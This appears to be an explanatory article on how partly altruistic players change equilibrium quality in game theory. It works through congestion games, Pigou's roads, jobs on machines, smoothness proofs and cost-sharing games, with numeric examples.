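# Altruistic players in games: effects on equilibrium quality and best-response dynamics

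## What is an altruistic player, and how is an equilibrium judged?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of all the parties. Game theorists usually assume that each party, or player, cares only about its own result. Players who each do the best they can for themselves often end up worse off as a group than they had to be. Traffic is the standard example, and the same problem arises in computer networks and shared infrastructure.

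Decades of economics experiments show that people are not always selfish. Since about 2008, computer scientists have studied what happens in games when players are partly altruistic, meaning that each gives some weight to the costs that fall on others. Altruism often helps, but Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) proved in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that in some families of games the worst stable outcome gets worse as altruism rises. A very small traffic problem can illustrate nearly all the definitions needed to understand this result.

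### Three drivers and two roads

Three drivers leave the same suburb for the same town each morning. The main road takes each driver 10 minutes if one of them uses it, 20 if two do and 30 if all three do. The bypass takes 32 minutes however many use it.

This is a game in the technical sense because it has players, a set of strategies for each player (here, main road or bypass), and a cost for each player under every combination of strategies. The social cost of a combination is the sum of all the players' costs. Since the drivers are interchangeable, only the number on each road matters, which leaves four cases. The potential, in the last column of the table, is explained below.

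| On the main road | On the bypass | Minutes on the main road | Social cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 72 | 62 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 96 | 96 |

A planner would send two drivers down the main road and one round the bypass, for a total travel time of 72 minutes. Selfish drivers would not keep to this split, because the driver on the bypass spends 32 minutes and would spend only 30 as the third car on the main road. Switching saves that driver 2 minutes but adds 10 minutes to each of the other two trips. Once all three are on the main road, no driver can save time by switching alone. A combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice is a pure Nash equilibrium, and this is the only one in the game.

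Two ratios measure how bad equilibria are. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The example has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 90/72 = 1.25. If the bypass takes only 30 minutes, three drivers on the main road still form an equilibrium, because a driver who switches to the bypass gains nothing. Two drivers on the main road and one on the bypass also form an equilibrium, with a social cost of 70, which is the minimum. The price of anarchy is then 90/70, about 1.29, and the price of stability is 1. For a family of games, researchers quote the highest value that any game in the family can reach, so a price of anarchy is a worst-case guarantee and gives little information about a typical game.

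In a pure Nash equilibrium each player settles on one strategy, while in a mixed one the players randomise independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser notion still. It is a probability distribution over combinations of all the players' strategies, such that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others went on as before. Every pure equilibrium is also a coarse one, so a guarantee for coarse equilibria covers pure ones too, though a stronger guarantee may hold for pure equilibria alone. Chen and colleagues prefer to prove guarantees for coarse equilibria where they can, because finding a Nash equilibrium can be computationally hard and they doubt that players with limited computing power reliably reach one.

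### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

The drivers are playing a congestion game, which has a set of resources, such as roads, network links or machines. Each strategy is a set of these resources, such as all the links on a route. Each resource e has a delay dₑ(x) that depends only on the number x of players using it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources it picked. If every strategy is a single resource, as with the two roads, the game is a singleton game. Chen and colleagues describe singleton games as each player picking one machine to run its job. A game is atomic if it has finitely many players, each large enough to affect the load, and nonatomic if traffic is a continuum in which any one driver is negligible.

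Not every game has a pure Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, somebody always wants to change. Congestion games with selfish players never have this problem, as Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved. The proof rests on a function that now carries his name. Rosenthal's potential is

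Φ = the sum, over all resources e, of dₑ(1) + dₑ(2) + … + dₑ(xₑ),

where xₑ is the number of players on e. One can think of the players on a road as having arrived one after another, each paying the delay at the moment of arrival. With all three drivers on the main road the potential is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, although the drivers actually spend 90 minutes.

Suppose one driver changes road. Leaving a road e with x users removes that road's last term, dₑ(x), from Φ, and this term equals the driver's cost on that road. Joining another road adds a term equal to the driver's cost there. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in the driver's own cost, whichever driver moves. Every selfish improvement lowers Φ by as much as it lowers that driver's cost, and Φ cannot fall forever in a finite game.

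This determines what happens under best-response dynamics, in which players take turns switching to their best strategy against the others' current choices. If all three drivers start on the bypass, the first to move cuts its journey from 32 minutes to 10, the second from 32 to 20, and the third from 32 to 30. The potential drops from 96 to 74, then 62, then 60. The social cost falls from 96 to 74, then 72, but rises to 90 with the third move. Selfish drivers therefore settle where the potential, not the social cost, is lowest.

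FIB's *Potential Games* (2026), lecture slides from the Barcelona School of Informatics, represents best-response dynamics as a graph, with a point for every combination of strategies and an arrow for every best-response move. An equilibrium is a point with no arrow leading out. If the arrows never form a cycle, the players must reach an equilibrium, though it may take a very long time. If there is a cycle, an equilibrium may still exist elsewhere in the graph, but the players could circle without reaching it.

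Fair cost-sharing games have the same structure, but the incentive is reversed. Users split each resource's fixed price evenly, so each pays less when more people use it. Suppose the main road costs 3 euros a day to keep open, the bypass costs 1 euro, and travel times are equal. If all three drivers use the main road, each pays 1 euro. A driver who switched to the bypass alone would also pay 1 euro, so nobody gains by switching. The group pays 3 euros in total but would pay only 1 if everyone took the bypass, so the price of anarchy in this example is 3, the number of players. This is the worst case for three selfish players. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, credit Anshelevich and colleagues with proving that the price of anarchy in these games equals the number of players.

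### Ledyard's model of altruism

The usual way to model altruism goes back to a survey of economic experiments, Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1993). In the simplest experiment it describes, four students receive 5 dollars each and put any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar given returns 50 cents to the giver and 1.50 dollars to the other three together, so a selfish player gives nothing. In practice, groups tend to give 40 to 60 per cent of what they have. One explanation Ledyard tried is that players maximise their own payoff plus a fixed multiple of the group's total payoff. Each dollar given costs the giver a net 50 cents and raises the group's total by a dollar, so anyone whose multiple is at least one half will give.

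Chen and colleagues, who cite a 1997 version of the survey, put the idea into this form:

perceived cost = (1 − α) × own cost + α × social cost.

The player tries to minimise its perceived cost, and α, between 0 and 1, is its altruism level. Because the social cost already includes the player's own cost, the formula simplifies to the player's own cost plus α times the other players' total cost. A selfish player has α = 0 and a full altruist has α = 1. Ledyard's break-even student has α = 1/3, since a third of the 1.50 dollars that go to others equals the 50 cents the student loses.

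Now let the three drivers be altruistic, all at the same level, and put them all on the main road. A driver who leaves for the bypass loses 2 minutes and saves the other two 20 minutes between them. The move is worth making if 20α is more than 2, that is, if α exceeds 1/10. Above that level the planner's arrangement becomes the only equilibrium, and the group spends 72 minutes where selfish drivers spend 90. (Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is a measure built from thresholds of this kind.)

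A full altruist gives its own cost the same weight as every other player's, so it won't make a sacrifice that exceeds the benefit to others. In the arrangement with two drivers on the main road, if one switched to the bypass, its trip would take 12 minutes longer and the other driver's would take 10 minutes less. A full altruist would therefore stay on the main road. A driver who gave no weight to its own time would switch, and the group's total travel time would rise by 2 minutes.

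*Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2008) shows that a full altruist behaves exactly like a selfish player who faces different delays. Instead of dₑ(x), the player faces x·dₑ(x) − (x − 1)·dₑ(x − 1), the amount by which the x-th user raises the total delay on that resource. On the main road, this increase is 10, 30 and 50 minutes for the first, second and third cars. On the bypass it is always 32, because an extra car doesn't slow the others down. A full altruist therefore joins the main road as the second car but not as the third. A partly altruistic player faces a weighted average of the actual delay and this increase. For the third car, that average is 30 + 20α, which passes 32 at α = 1/10, as before. If drivers differ in α, they face different delays on the same road. Rosenthal's argument needs the delays to be the same for everyone, so it does not establish whether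 mixed groups still settle.

Chen and colleagues use this simple linear form for qualitative insight into how altruism affects outcomes, and they do not claim that it captures how people really behave. For outside support, they cite Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, which predicts that an animal will help another when r times the benefit to the other exceeds the cost to itself, where r measures how closely the two are related. This is the inequality the drivers just used, with r in place of α.

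### Judging outcomes by what they actually cost

Altruism changes what players want, but a driver who gladly gives up 2 minutes still loses 2 minutes. Chen and colleagues are interested in how the whole system performs, regardless of how its users feel about it, so they compute the price of anarchy and the price of stability from the original social cost and leave out the altruistic part of players' perceived costs.

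When all n players have the same α, judging an equilibrium by total perceived cost or by social cost gives the same result, because total perceived cost is (1 − α + αn) times the social cost and the multiplier cancels out of any ratio. The choice matters when α differs between players, because summing perceived costs would then weight some players' costs more heavily than others'. In Chen and colleagues' model, a player cares about the others' actual costs but not about the pleasure or pain those others get from being altruists themselves.

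### Altruism in a crowd

In a nonatomic game the formula runs into a difficulty. If a driver is a negligible part of the traffic, nothing that driver does changes the social cost, and a weight on the social cost has nothing to act on. Chen and colleagues get round it by starting with finitely many drivers and letting the number grow while the total volume of traffic stays fixed. The delay that one driver adds to each other driver shrinks, but the number of drivers who suffer it grows in proportion, and the product settles at a definite value. On a road carrying traffic f it is f times dₑ′(f), where dₑ′ is the rate at which delay rises with traffic. The driver's perceived delay on that road is therefore

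dₑ(f) + α·f·dₑ′(f).

The first term is the driver's own delay and the second is α times the delay the driver adds for everybody else.

If three units of continuous traffic replace the three drivers, the main road takes 10f minutes when it carries f units, and the bypass still takes 32. Selfish traffic all takes the main road, for 30 minutes per unit and 90 in total. Full altruists perceive the main road as taking 20f minutes, so they split between the roads such that 20f = 32, or f = 1.6. The total is then 70.4 minutes, the lowest possible.

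Chen and colleagues suggest a psychological reading, in which the derivative corresponds to asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Someone who says that one more car makes no difference to pollution is instead reasoning about a single negligible driver, whose effect is zero. Altruism can also be read in monetary terms. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that each road user pay a toll equal to the cost they impose on others. If the toll varies with traffic, a selfish driver who pays it has the same incentives as an altruist, and α becomes the rate at which that driver trades money against time.

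### Converting between scales

Papers measure altruism on several scales, so a level of one half can mean very different things in different papers. Hoefer and Skopalik use the same scale as Chen and colleagues, with a different letter. Apt and Schäfer use Ledyard's original form, which adds a multiple a of the social welfare to each player's own payoff, or of the social cost to each player's own cost when players minimise costs. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010) weight the player's own cost by 1 − ξ and the sum of everyone else's costs by ξ. Chen and Kempe (2008) use the average cost per player where the others use the total. Apt and Schäfer proved that results about when a best outcome is stable carry over between these scales.

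The remaining scale comes from work on artificial agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study reward exchange, a contract under which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The contract changes what each agent receives, so an agent that cares only about its own reward makes the same choices under it as an altruist would without a contract.

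| Source | What the player weighs | α equals | Setting for a full altruist | Setting for α = 1/2 with three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues; Hoefer and Skopalik | (1 − α) × own + α × total | α | 1 | 1/2 |
| Apt and Schäfer | own + a × total | a/(1 + a) | none; approached as a grows | 1 |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | (1 − ξ) × own + ξ × others' total | ξ/(1 − ξ) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
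| Chen and Kempe | (1 − b) × own + b × average | b/(n − (n − 1)b) | 1 | 3/4 |
| Willis and colleagues | s × own + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × others' total | (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) | 1/n | 1/2 |

Values of ξ above 1/2 have no corresponding α up to 1, because they describe players who care more about any other player than about themselves. The table's conversions for Chen and Kempe's scale and for reward exchange depend on the number of players. For example, agents who keep half their reward have α = 1/2 in a group of three but 1/100 in a group of 101, because the half they give away is split among more players.

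### What the model leaves out

In the linear model α is fixed, so a player gives the same weight to a generous neighbour as to a freeloader, whatever it believes about their motives. Chen and colleagues mention richer models from economics, including some in which people are altruistic only towards those they believe to be altruists, and others in which people repay kind intentions and punish hostile ones. They judge such models better suited to explaining experiments than to their own kind of analysis. The evidence that beliefs matter is fairly solid. Ledyard reports a repeated finding that people who cooperate expect much more cooperation from others than non-cooperators do, though it is less clear whether the expectation leads to the choice or the other way round.

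The altruist's objective also ignores fairness. Saving one minute for each of ten people counts the same as saving ten minutes for one of them, no matter how late that person already is. Ledyard compared the altruist with a player who dislikes unequal payoffs and with one who is willing to contribute as long as enough others do for the contributors to come out ahead. The three types lead to different predictions. For example, if the experimenter doubles all the payoffs, the altruist contributes the same amount, while the other two contribute less.

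The experiments he surveyed do not clearly support one model over another. When a dollar given returned 30 cents to the giver, groups of 40 and 100 contributed at higher rates than groups of 4 and 10. Linear altruism predicts this, since the same gift does more good in a larger group. When the return was 75 cents, group size made no significant difference.

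## In which games does equal altruism improve the worst equilibrium?

The three drivers reached the planner's arrangement as soon as α exceeded 1/10. Other road networks have other thresholds, and in some games altruism doesn't help. When every player has the same α, the clearest improvements are in nonatomic traffic and singleton games.

### Pigou's two roads

Pigou gave the standard example of how selfish routing wastes time. One unit of traffic has to travel from one town to another. A narrow road takes x hours when it carries a share x of the traffic, and a wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so selfish drivers all use it, and the total time is 1. If the traffic split evenly, half of it would take half an hour and the other half a full hour, for a total of 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, which is also the highest possible on any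 network with linear delays, as Meir and Parkes recount in *Playing the Wrong Game* (2014).

A driver with altruism level α perceives the narrow road as taking x + αx hours. Traffic settles where the two roads seem equally slow, at (1 + α)x = 1. The narrow road therefore carries 1/(1 + α) of the traffic, and the total time is

x² + (1 − x) = (1 + α + α²)/(1 + α)².

At α = 0.5, where drivers give others half the weight they give themselves, two thirds of the traffic takes the narrow road and the total is 7/9. At α = 1, the split is even and the total is 3/4, the optimum. An α of 0.5 is therefore enough to remove eight ninths of the waste.

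### The worst pair of roads

At α = 0.5 Pigou's roads have a ratio of 28/27, or about 1.04, but a different wide road gives a worse one. Let the wide road take 1 + α hours instead of 1. Even when the narrow road carries everybody, altruists perceive it as taking 1 + α hours, so none of them has a reason to leave. The total time is 1. A planner would keep only (1 + α)/2 of the traffic on the narrow road, for a total of (3 + 2α − α²)/4. The ratio is therefore

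4/(3 + 2α − α²).

For α = 0.5, the wide road takes 1.5 hours. The planner would send a quarter of the traffic along it, reducing the total travel time to 0.9375, so the ratio is about 1.067. Altruism has no effect in this game until α passes 0.5, because the wide road is just long enough to deter anyone less altruistic.

Chen and colleagues proved that no nonatomic game with linear delays is worse than this one, however many roads and destinations it has, provided that everyone has the same α. The proof compares the equilibrium flow f with the best flow g. Let pₑ be the delay that an altruist perceives on road e at equilibrium. Everybody is already on a route that seems fastest, so if the perceived delays stayed fixed, rerouting the traffic from f to g could not lower the total perceived delay. In symbols, the sum of (gₑ − fₑ)pₑ over all roads is at least zero. For any single road with a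 linear delay, a little algebra gives

gₑdₑ(gₑ) ≥ fₑdₑ(fₑ)/ρ + (gₑ − fₑ)pₑ, with ρ = 4/(3 + 2α − α²).

Adding this up over all the roads shows that the total delay of the best flow is at least 1/ρ times that of the equilibrium. The two roads above meet this bound exactly, so no network has a worse equilibrium relative to its best flow. The same reasoning shows that, for other classes of delay function, the worst case on two roads, one with a constant delay, is as bad as the worst case on any network.

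### Delays that rise steeply

On real networks, delay can rise sharply near capacity, and linear functions don't capture this. Chen and colleagues' most general bound is that the price of anarchy is at most 1/α for all semiconvex delays. A delay function d is semiconvex if x·d(x), the total time spent on a road with traffic x, is a convex function of x, so each extra unit of traffic adds at least as much total time as the one before.

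The proof uses a version of Rosenthal's potential, with integrals in place of sums because the traffic is continuous and with the perceived delay in place of the actual one:

Φ(f) = the sum, over all roads e, of ∫₀^fₑ (dₑ(t) + α·t·dₑ′(t)) dt.

Altruistic traffic is at equilibrium exactly where Φ is lowest. The social cost C(f) has the same form with α replaced by 1, since dₑ(t) + t·dₑ′(t) is the derivative of t·dₑ(t). Delays never fall as traffic grows, so the term t·dₑ′(t) is never negative, and for every flow

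α·C(f) ≤ Φ(f) ≤ C(f).

The potential therefore never strays from the social cost by more than a factor of 1/α. Now let f be the equilibrium and g the best flow. Then

C(f) ≤ Φ(f)/α ≤ Φ(g)/α ≤ C(g)/α.

The first and last steps use the inequality just given, and the middle step holds because the equilibrium minimises Φ. The total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most twice the optimum at α = 0.5 and at most ten times the optimum at α = 0.1. The bound is useless at α = 0, where steep delays can make selfish traffic arbitrarily inefficient.

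With two roads, the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the lowest possible total can be arbitrarily close to 1/α. Suppose one unit of traffic is choosing between a narrow road and a wide one. The narrow road has no delay until it carries 99 per cent of the traffic, then its delay rises linearly to 1 hour when everybody uses it. The wide road always takes 51 hours. When everyone is on the narrow road, the delay there rises at a rate of 100 hours per unit of traffic, so a driver with α = 0.5 perceives 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 hours and has no reason to switch. The total time is 1. If 1 per cent of the drivers took the wide road, everyone else would travel without delay and the total would be 0.51. The ratio is 1.96, and a steeper rise in delay with a correspondingly slower wide road brings it closer to 2.

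These delays have a sharp bend, and smoother ones behave better. For polynomials of degree k with nonnegative coefficients, the exact price of anarchy is

1 / (1 + αk − k·((1 + αk)/(1 + k))^(1 + 1/k)).

Chen and colleagues wrote that this tends to 1/α as the degree grows. Milchtaich's *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (2021) corrected the limit to 1/(α(1 − ln α)), which is a good deal lower. The 1/α bound is still correct, and the road with the sharp bend shows that no tighter bound holds for all semiconvex delays.

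| Delays in the nonatomic game | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Polynomial, degree up to 4 | 2.15 | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Polynomial, any degree | no limit | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Any semiconvex | no limit | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

All these figures also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, so drivers who randomise or coordinate loosely cannot do worse. The same figures apply to selfish drivers who pay Pigou's toll, if the toll varies with traffic.

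### More altruism in the same game

Altruism could in principle worsen the worst equilibrium on a particular network even as the price of anarchy over all networks falls. Each figure in the table describes the worst game at that value of α, and the worst game changes with α.

Milchtaich ruled this out for nonatomic games in which both the delay on each road and the marginal social cost (the rate at which total delay grows with traffic) rise strictly. In any one such game, a higher shared α either leaves the equilibrium flow as it was or strictly lowers the social cost. The reason is that the potential at level α is a blend:

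Φ = (1 − α) × selfish potential + α × social cost.

Raising α cannot raise the social cost of the equilibrium. Suppose it did. The new equilibrium minimises the new blend of social cost and selfish potential, so its selfish potential would have to be lower than the old one's. But the old blend gave selfish potential more weight, so the new flow would have had a lower value under the old blend too, and the old flow would not have been an equilibrium. This argument requires everyone to minimise the same blend. When only part of the traffic is altruistic, *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) guarantees an improvement only on certain networks.

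Milchtaich found the same pattern when delays are linear and a finite number of large players can split their traffic between routes, as a haulage company can. The social cost at equilibrium never rises with α, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 + α) + 1/2. This bound falls from 3/2 for selfish players to 1 for full altruists. In one example, three players each ship one unit, which they can split between a three-link path and a four-link path. Selfish players send 90 per cent by the short path, at a total cost of 9.69. As α rises, they send more by the short path, and from α = 1/3 they send everything that way, which gives the lowest possible total cost of 9.

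### Jobs on machines

In an atomic game each player has to be on one resource or another, which makes equilibria somewhat worse. Suppose two people each have one job to run. Machine A takes 1 minute if it has one job and 2 minutes if it has both. Machine B takes 2 + α minutes for one job and twice that for two. If both jobs are on A, each takes 2 minutes, for a total of 4. Moving one job to B would add α minutes to its owner's time and save the other person 1 minute, which the owner counts as α minutes. These effects cancel, so the owner has no reason to move, although the move would cut the total to 3 + α.

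The ratio in this example is 4/(3 + α). Chen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that this is the worst possible ratio for pure equilibria of singleton games with linear delays. With α = 0, the example is the smallest in a series that Lücking, Mavronicolas and colleagues used in *A New Model for Selfish Routing* when proving the selfish bound of 4/3 for machines of different speeds. At α = 0.5 the ratio is about 1.14, compared with 1.07 for continuous traffic. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding, because jobs cannot be split.

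At α = 1 the ratio is 1, so full altruists always balance the machines optimally. This is true for all semiconvex delays, not just linear ones. Each machine has a list of the amounts by which its first job, its second job and so on raise the total delay. When delays are semiconvex, the amounts on each list never decrease. A machine with k jobs uses the first k amounts on its list, and the social cost is the sum of the amounts in use on all machines. A full altruist moves whenever the last amount in use on its machine is larger than the next unused amount on another. Once nobody wants to move, no amount in use exceeds any unused one. With n jobs, the amounts in use are then the n smallest across all the lists, so no arrangement can have a lower total.

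Without semiconvexity, full altruists can get stuck in an outcome with a higher total time than necessary. Suppose three jobs can each run on either of two machines. On the first, a job takes 1 minute if it runs alone and 3 minutes if two or three jobs share the machine. On the second, a job always takes 3.5 minutes. With all three jobs on the first machine, the total is 9 minutes. If one owner moves to the second machine, the other two jobs still take 3 minutes each and the total rises to 9.5, so a full altruist stays. If two owners moved together, the total would fall to 8.

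Milchtaich proved that in each individual singleton game too, if the lists of added delays never decrease, every pure equilibrium at a higher shared α is at least as good as every pure equilibrium at a lower one. His proof relies on a property he calls flow monotonicity, which means that any arrangement of jobs can be turned into any other by moving one job at a time, with the load on each machine only rising or only falling along the way. In games with this property, every equilibrium minimises the potential, so the argument about blends applies again. A few simple road networks also have the property. Many atomic games in which players choose several resources at once do not, and in those games altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse.

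### Randomised choices on machines

These guarantees for machines cover only pure equilibria. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) extends an example of Lücking and colleagues to show that altruism can fail to improve the worst equilibrium at all when players randomise.

Suppose m people each have one job to run on one of m identical machines, and a machine with x jobs takes x minutes. The best arrangement puts one job on each machine, for a total of m minutes across all people. If everyone instead picks a machine uniformly at random, each person shares a machine with (m − 1)/m other jobs on average, and so expects to spend 1 + (m − 1)/m = 2 − 1/m minutes. The expected total is 2m − 1 minutes, and its ratio to the optimum is 2 − 1/m, which is 1.5 with two machines, 1.9 with ten and 1.99 with a hundred.

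Everyone choosing a machine at random is an equilibrium at every altruism level. If everyone else chooses at random, every machine gives the remaining person the same expected delay. The expected harm to others is also the same, because the job slows down (m − 1)/m other jobs on average, by 1 minute each. No weight on the harm can therefore make one machine better than another. With full altruists, the price of anarchy is 1 for pure equilibria and at least nearly 2 for mixed ones, so the gap between the two widens as α rises.

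The loss occurs when jobs collide on some machines while others stand idle, and it is serious only when there are about as many machines as jobs. If n people choose at random among m identical machines and n is a multiple of m, the ratio of the expected total to the optimum is 1 + (m − 1)/n. For a hundred jobs on ten machines, the expected total is 1,090 minutes and the optimum is 1,000. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if one person favours a particular machine even slightly, everyone else strictly prefers to avoid it, whatever their α.

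## Why can altruism make the worst equilibrium worse?

Altruism helped with continuous traffic and with jobs on machines because every pure equilibrium in those games minimises the potential. In many other atomic games, players can get stuck in an equilibrium that does not minimise it, and altruism can create such equilibria in games where selfish players have none.

### Two people with the same aim

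In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan imagined two people who each decide whether to push a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Both people are utilitarians who want the most valuable outcome, so they share the same objective, which makes this a common-interest game.

Both pushing is an equilibrium, and so is neither pushing, because someone who pushed alone would cut the value from 6 to 0. Regan's point was that utilitarian players can reach the best outcome but need not. The best outcome is always an equilibrium for them, since no change by one person can improve on it. But two people who end up with 6 have also each done the best they could, given what the other did. Regan argued that people should find out who else is willing to co-operate and then play their part in that group's best plan, which takes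 more than choosing a best response.

Full altruists turn any game into a common-interest game, because they all minimise the social cost. They can therefore get stuck, as Regan described, at a bad outcome that no player can improve by acting alone, even if selfish players in the same game would not.

### A selfish move that helps in the end

A two-player example from Milchtaich shows how altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse. Ann and Ben each have a job that can run either on machine A alone or on any two of machines B, C and D, one after the other. When t jobs use a machine, each job spends t + 9 hours on A, t + 2.5 on B, and 2t + 1 on C or D.

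In the best arrangement, both jobs use B, one also uses C, and the other also uses D. Each job takes 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 hours, for a total of 15. When the players are selfish, every equilibrium is of this kind.

Now suppose Ann is on A and Ben is on C and D. Ann's job takes 10 hours and Ben's takes 6, for a total of 16. If Ann is selfish, she switches to B and C, where her job takes 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 hours. This saves her 1.5 hours, but Ben's job now takes 8 hours, so the total rises to 16.5. Ben then has a reason to swap C for B. Once he does, both jobs take 7.5 hours and the total falls to 15, which is the best arrangement.

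If Ann is altruistic, she moves only if her 1.5 hours are more than α times Ben's 2, so she stays on A when α is at least 0.75. Ben has no reason to move either, because any other choice would lengthen his own job without shortening Ann's enough to make up for it. The price of anarchy in this game is therefore 1 when α is below 0.75 and 16/15 when α is at least 0.75.

Chen and colleagues explain the general pattern in the same way. A change of strategy can affect many other players, and an altruist who worries about them accepts more states as stable. This is only a tendency, because altruists also leave some states that selfish players accept, as the three drivers on the main road did. As α rises, players become less willing to make moves that benefit themselves but harm others, and more willing to make sacrifices that help others. The worst equilibrium gets worse when altruists refuse the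 only moves that lead out of a bad state. A larger set of stable states may also contain better ones, so the price of stability can fall while the price of anarchy rises.

### Three players and six resources

In atomic congestion games with linear delays, the loss can be much larger than one part in fifteen. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when every player has the same α, the price of anarchy is at most

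(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The bound is 2.5 for selfish players, 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 for full altruists. Chen and colleagues found a game with three players and six resources that reaches the bound exactly at each α. Each player chooses between a short option and a long one.

| Player | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H₀, G₀ | H₁, H₂, G₁ |
| 2 | H₁, G₁ | H₂, H₀, G₂ |
| 3 | H₂, G₂ | H₀, H₁, G₀ |

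A G resource with x users has a delay of x, and an H resource with x users has a delay of (1 + α)x. If everyone takes the short option, no two players share a resource. If everyone takes the long option, each H resource has two users and each G resource has one.

At α = 0, when everyone takes the short option, each player's cost is 1 + 1 = 2, for a total of 6. When everyone takes the long option, each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. If player 1 alone then switches to the short option, H₀ has three users and G₀ has two, so player 1's cost is 3 + 2 = 5, the same as before. Nobody gains by switching, and the ratio of the two totals is 15/6 = 2.5.

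At α = 1, the cost of an H resource to each user is twice its number of users. If all players take their short options, each has a cost of 3, for a total of 9. If all take their long options, each has a cost of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27. If player 1 then switches from long to short, its cost falls from 9 to 6 + 2 = 8. Player 2's cost rises by 2 on H₀ and falls by 2 on H₂. Player 3's cost rises by 2 on H₀, falls by 2 on H₁ and rises by 1 on G₀. The net increase of 1 for the other players cancels player 1's decrease, so the total stays at 27 and a full altruist has no reason to switch. The ratio of the long total to the short total is 3.

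The delays in this family of games change with α, so the rise from 2.5 to 3 compares two different games. But altruism also makes the worst equilibrium worse when the delays are fixed at their α = 1 values. Selfish players would then leave the long options, because each saves 1 by doing so, and their only equilibrium is the optimum of 9, while full altruists can stay in the long options at an equilibrium of 27.

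The example relies on a tie, which a small change removes. Suppose each short option has a fixed extra delay of 0.1. A player who switches to it alone then saves only 0.9 and still adds a total of 1 to the others' delays, so anyone with α above 0.9 strictly prefers to stay. The total delay is then 27 when 9.3 is possible, a ratio of 2.9. With α below 0.9, the only pure equilibrium is the one where everyone takes the short option.

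Caragiannis and colleagues came arbitrarily close to the same bound even with games in which each player uses a single resource. The better guarantee for machines, 4/(3 + α), applies only when every job can run on every machine.

### The smoothness proof

Chen and colleagues use smoothness, a method Tim Roughgarden developed for selfish players, to show that no linear game is worse than the one above. The method compares an equilibrium with the optimum by letting one player at a time switch to its strategy in the optimum.

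Let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome. Write C for the social cost, Cᵢ for player i's own cost and C₋ᵢ for the cost of everyone else. Let sⁱ be the outcome when player i alone switches to its strategy in s*. Since s is an equilibrium, the switch cannot lower player i's perceived cost, so

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sⁱ) + α·(C₋ᵢ(sⁱ) − C₋ᵢ(s)).

The first term on the right is what the player would pay after switching. The second is the harm it would do to others, weighted by α. Adding up these inequalities for all players gives C(s) on the left. Now suppose one can show that the right-hand sides add up to at most λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), for some numbers λ and μ with μ below 1. Then

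C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), and so C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

A game is smooth for a given λ and μ if the bound on the right-hand sides holds for every pair of outcomes, equilibrium or not. The bound therefore also holds on average when players randomise, so the result covers coarse correlated equilibria and the long-run average of play when players learn from past rounds.

What remains is to find λ and μ for linear games. Chen and colleagues first show that it is enough to consider resources whose delay equals the number of users. Take one such resource, with x users in s and y users in s*. Each of the y players who switch to it would pay at most x + 1 and delay each of the x existing users by 1, so its perceived cost there is at most x + 1 + αx. Each of the x players who leave it would save the other x − 1 users 1 each, which counts as a credit of α(x − 1). In total, the resource contributes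 at most

((1 + α)x + 1)·y − α·x(x − 1).

For all whole numbers x and y, this is no more than

((5 + 4α)/3)·y² + ((1 − α)/3)·x².

The resource adds y² to the social cost of s* and x² to that of s, so λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3. Dividing λ by 1 − μ = (2 + α)/3 gives (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The two expressions are equal when (x, y) is (2, 1) or (1, 1). These are the loads on the H and G resources in the three-player game, which is why that game reaches the bound. In the proof, as the altruism level α goes from 0 to 1, μ falls from 1/3 to 0, which improves the guarantee, but λ rises from 5/3 to 3, which more than cancels the improvement.

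If players have different levels of altruism, the same proof works with the highest level, α_max, applied to the harm and the lowest, α_min, applied to the credit. The price of anarchy is then at most

(5 + 2α_max + 2α_min)/(2 − α_max + 2α_min).

When all players have the same α, this bound reduces to the earlier formula. With both selfish players and full altruists, it gives 7, which is much weaker than the bound for either type alone. But 7 is only an upper bound, and Chen and colleagues' matching example assumes that all players have the same α.

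### Sharing a fixed cost

Altruism does more damage in fair cost-sharing games, where users split a facility's price. Chen and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy for n players with the same α is

n/(1 − α).

With ten players, it is 10 if they are selfish and 20 at α = 0.5. It has no upper limit for full altruists.

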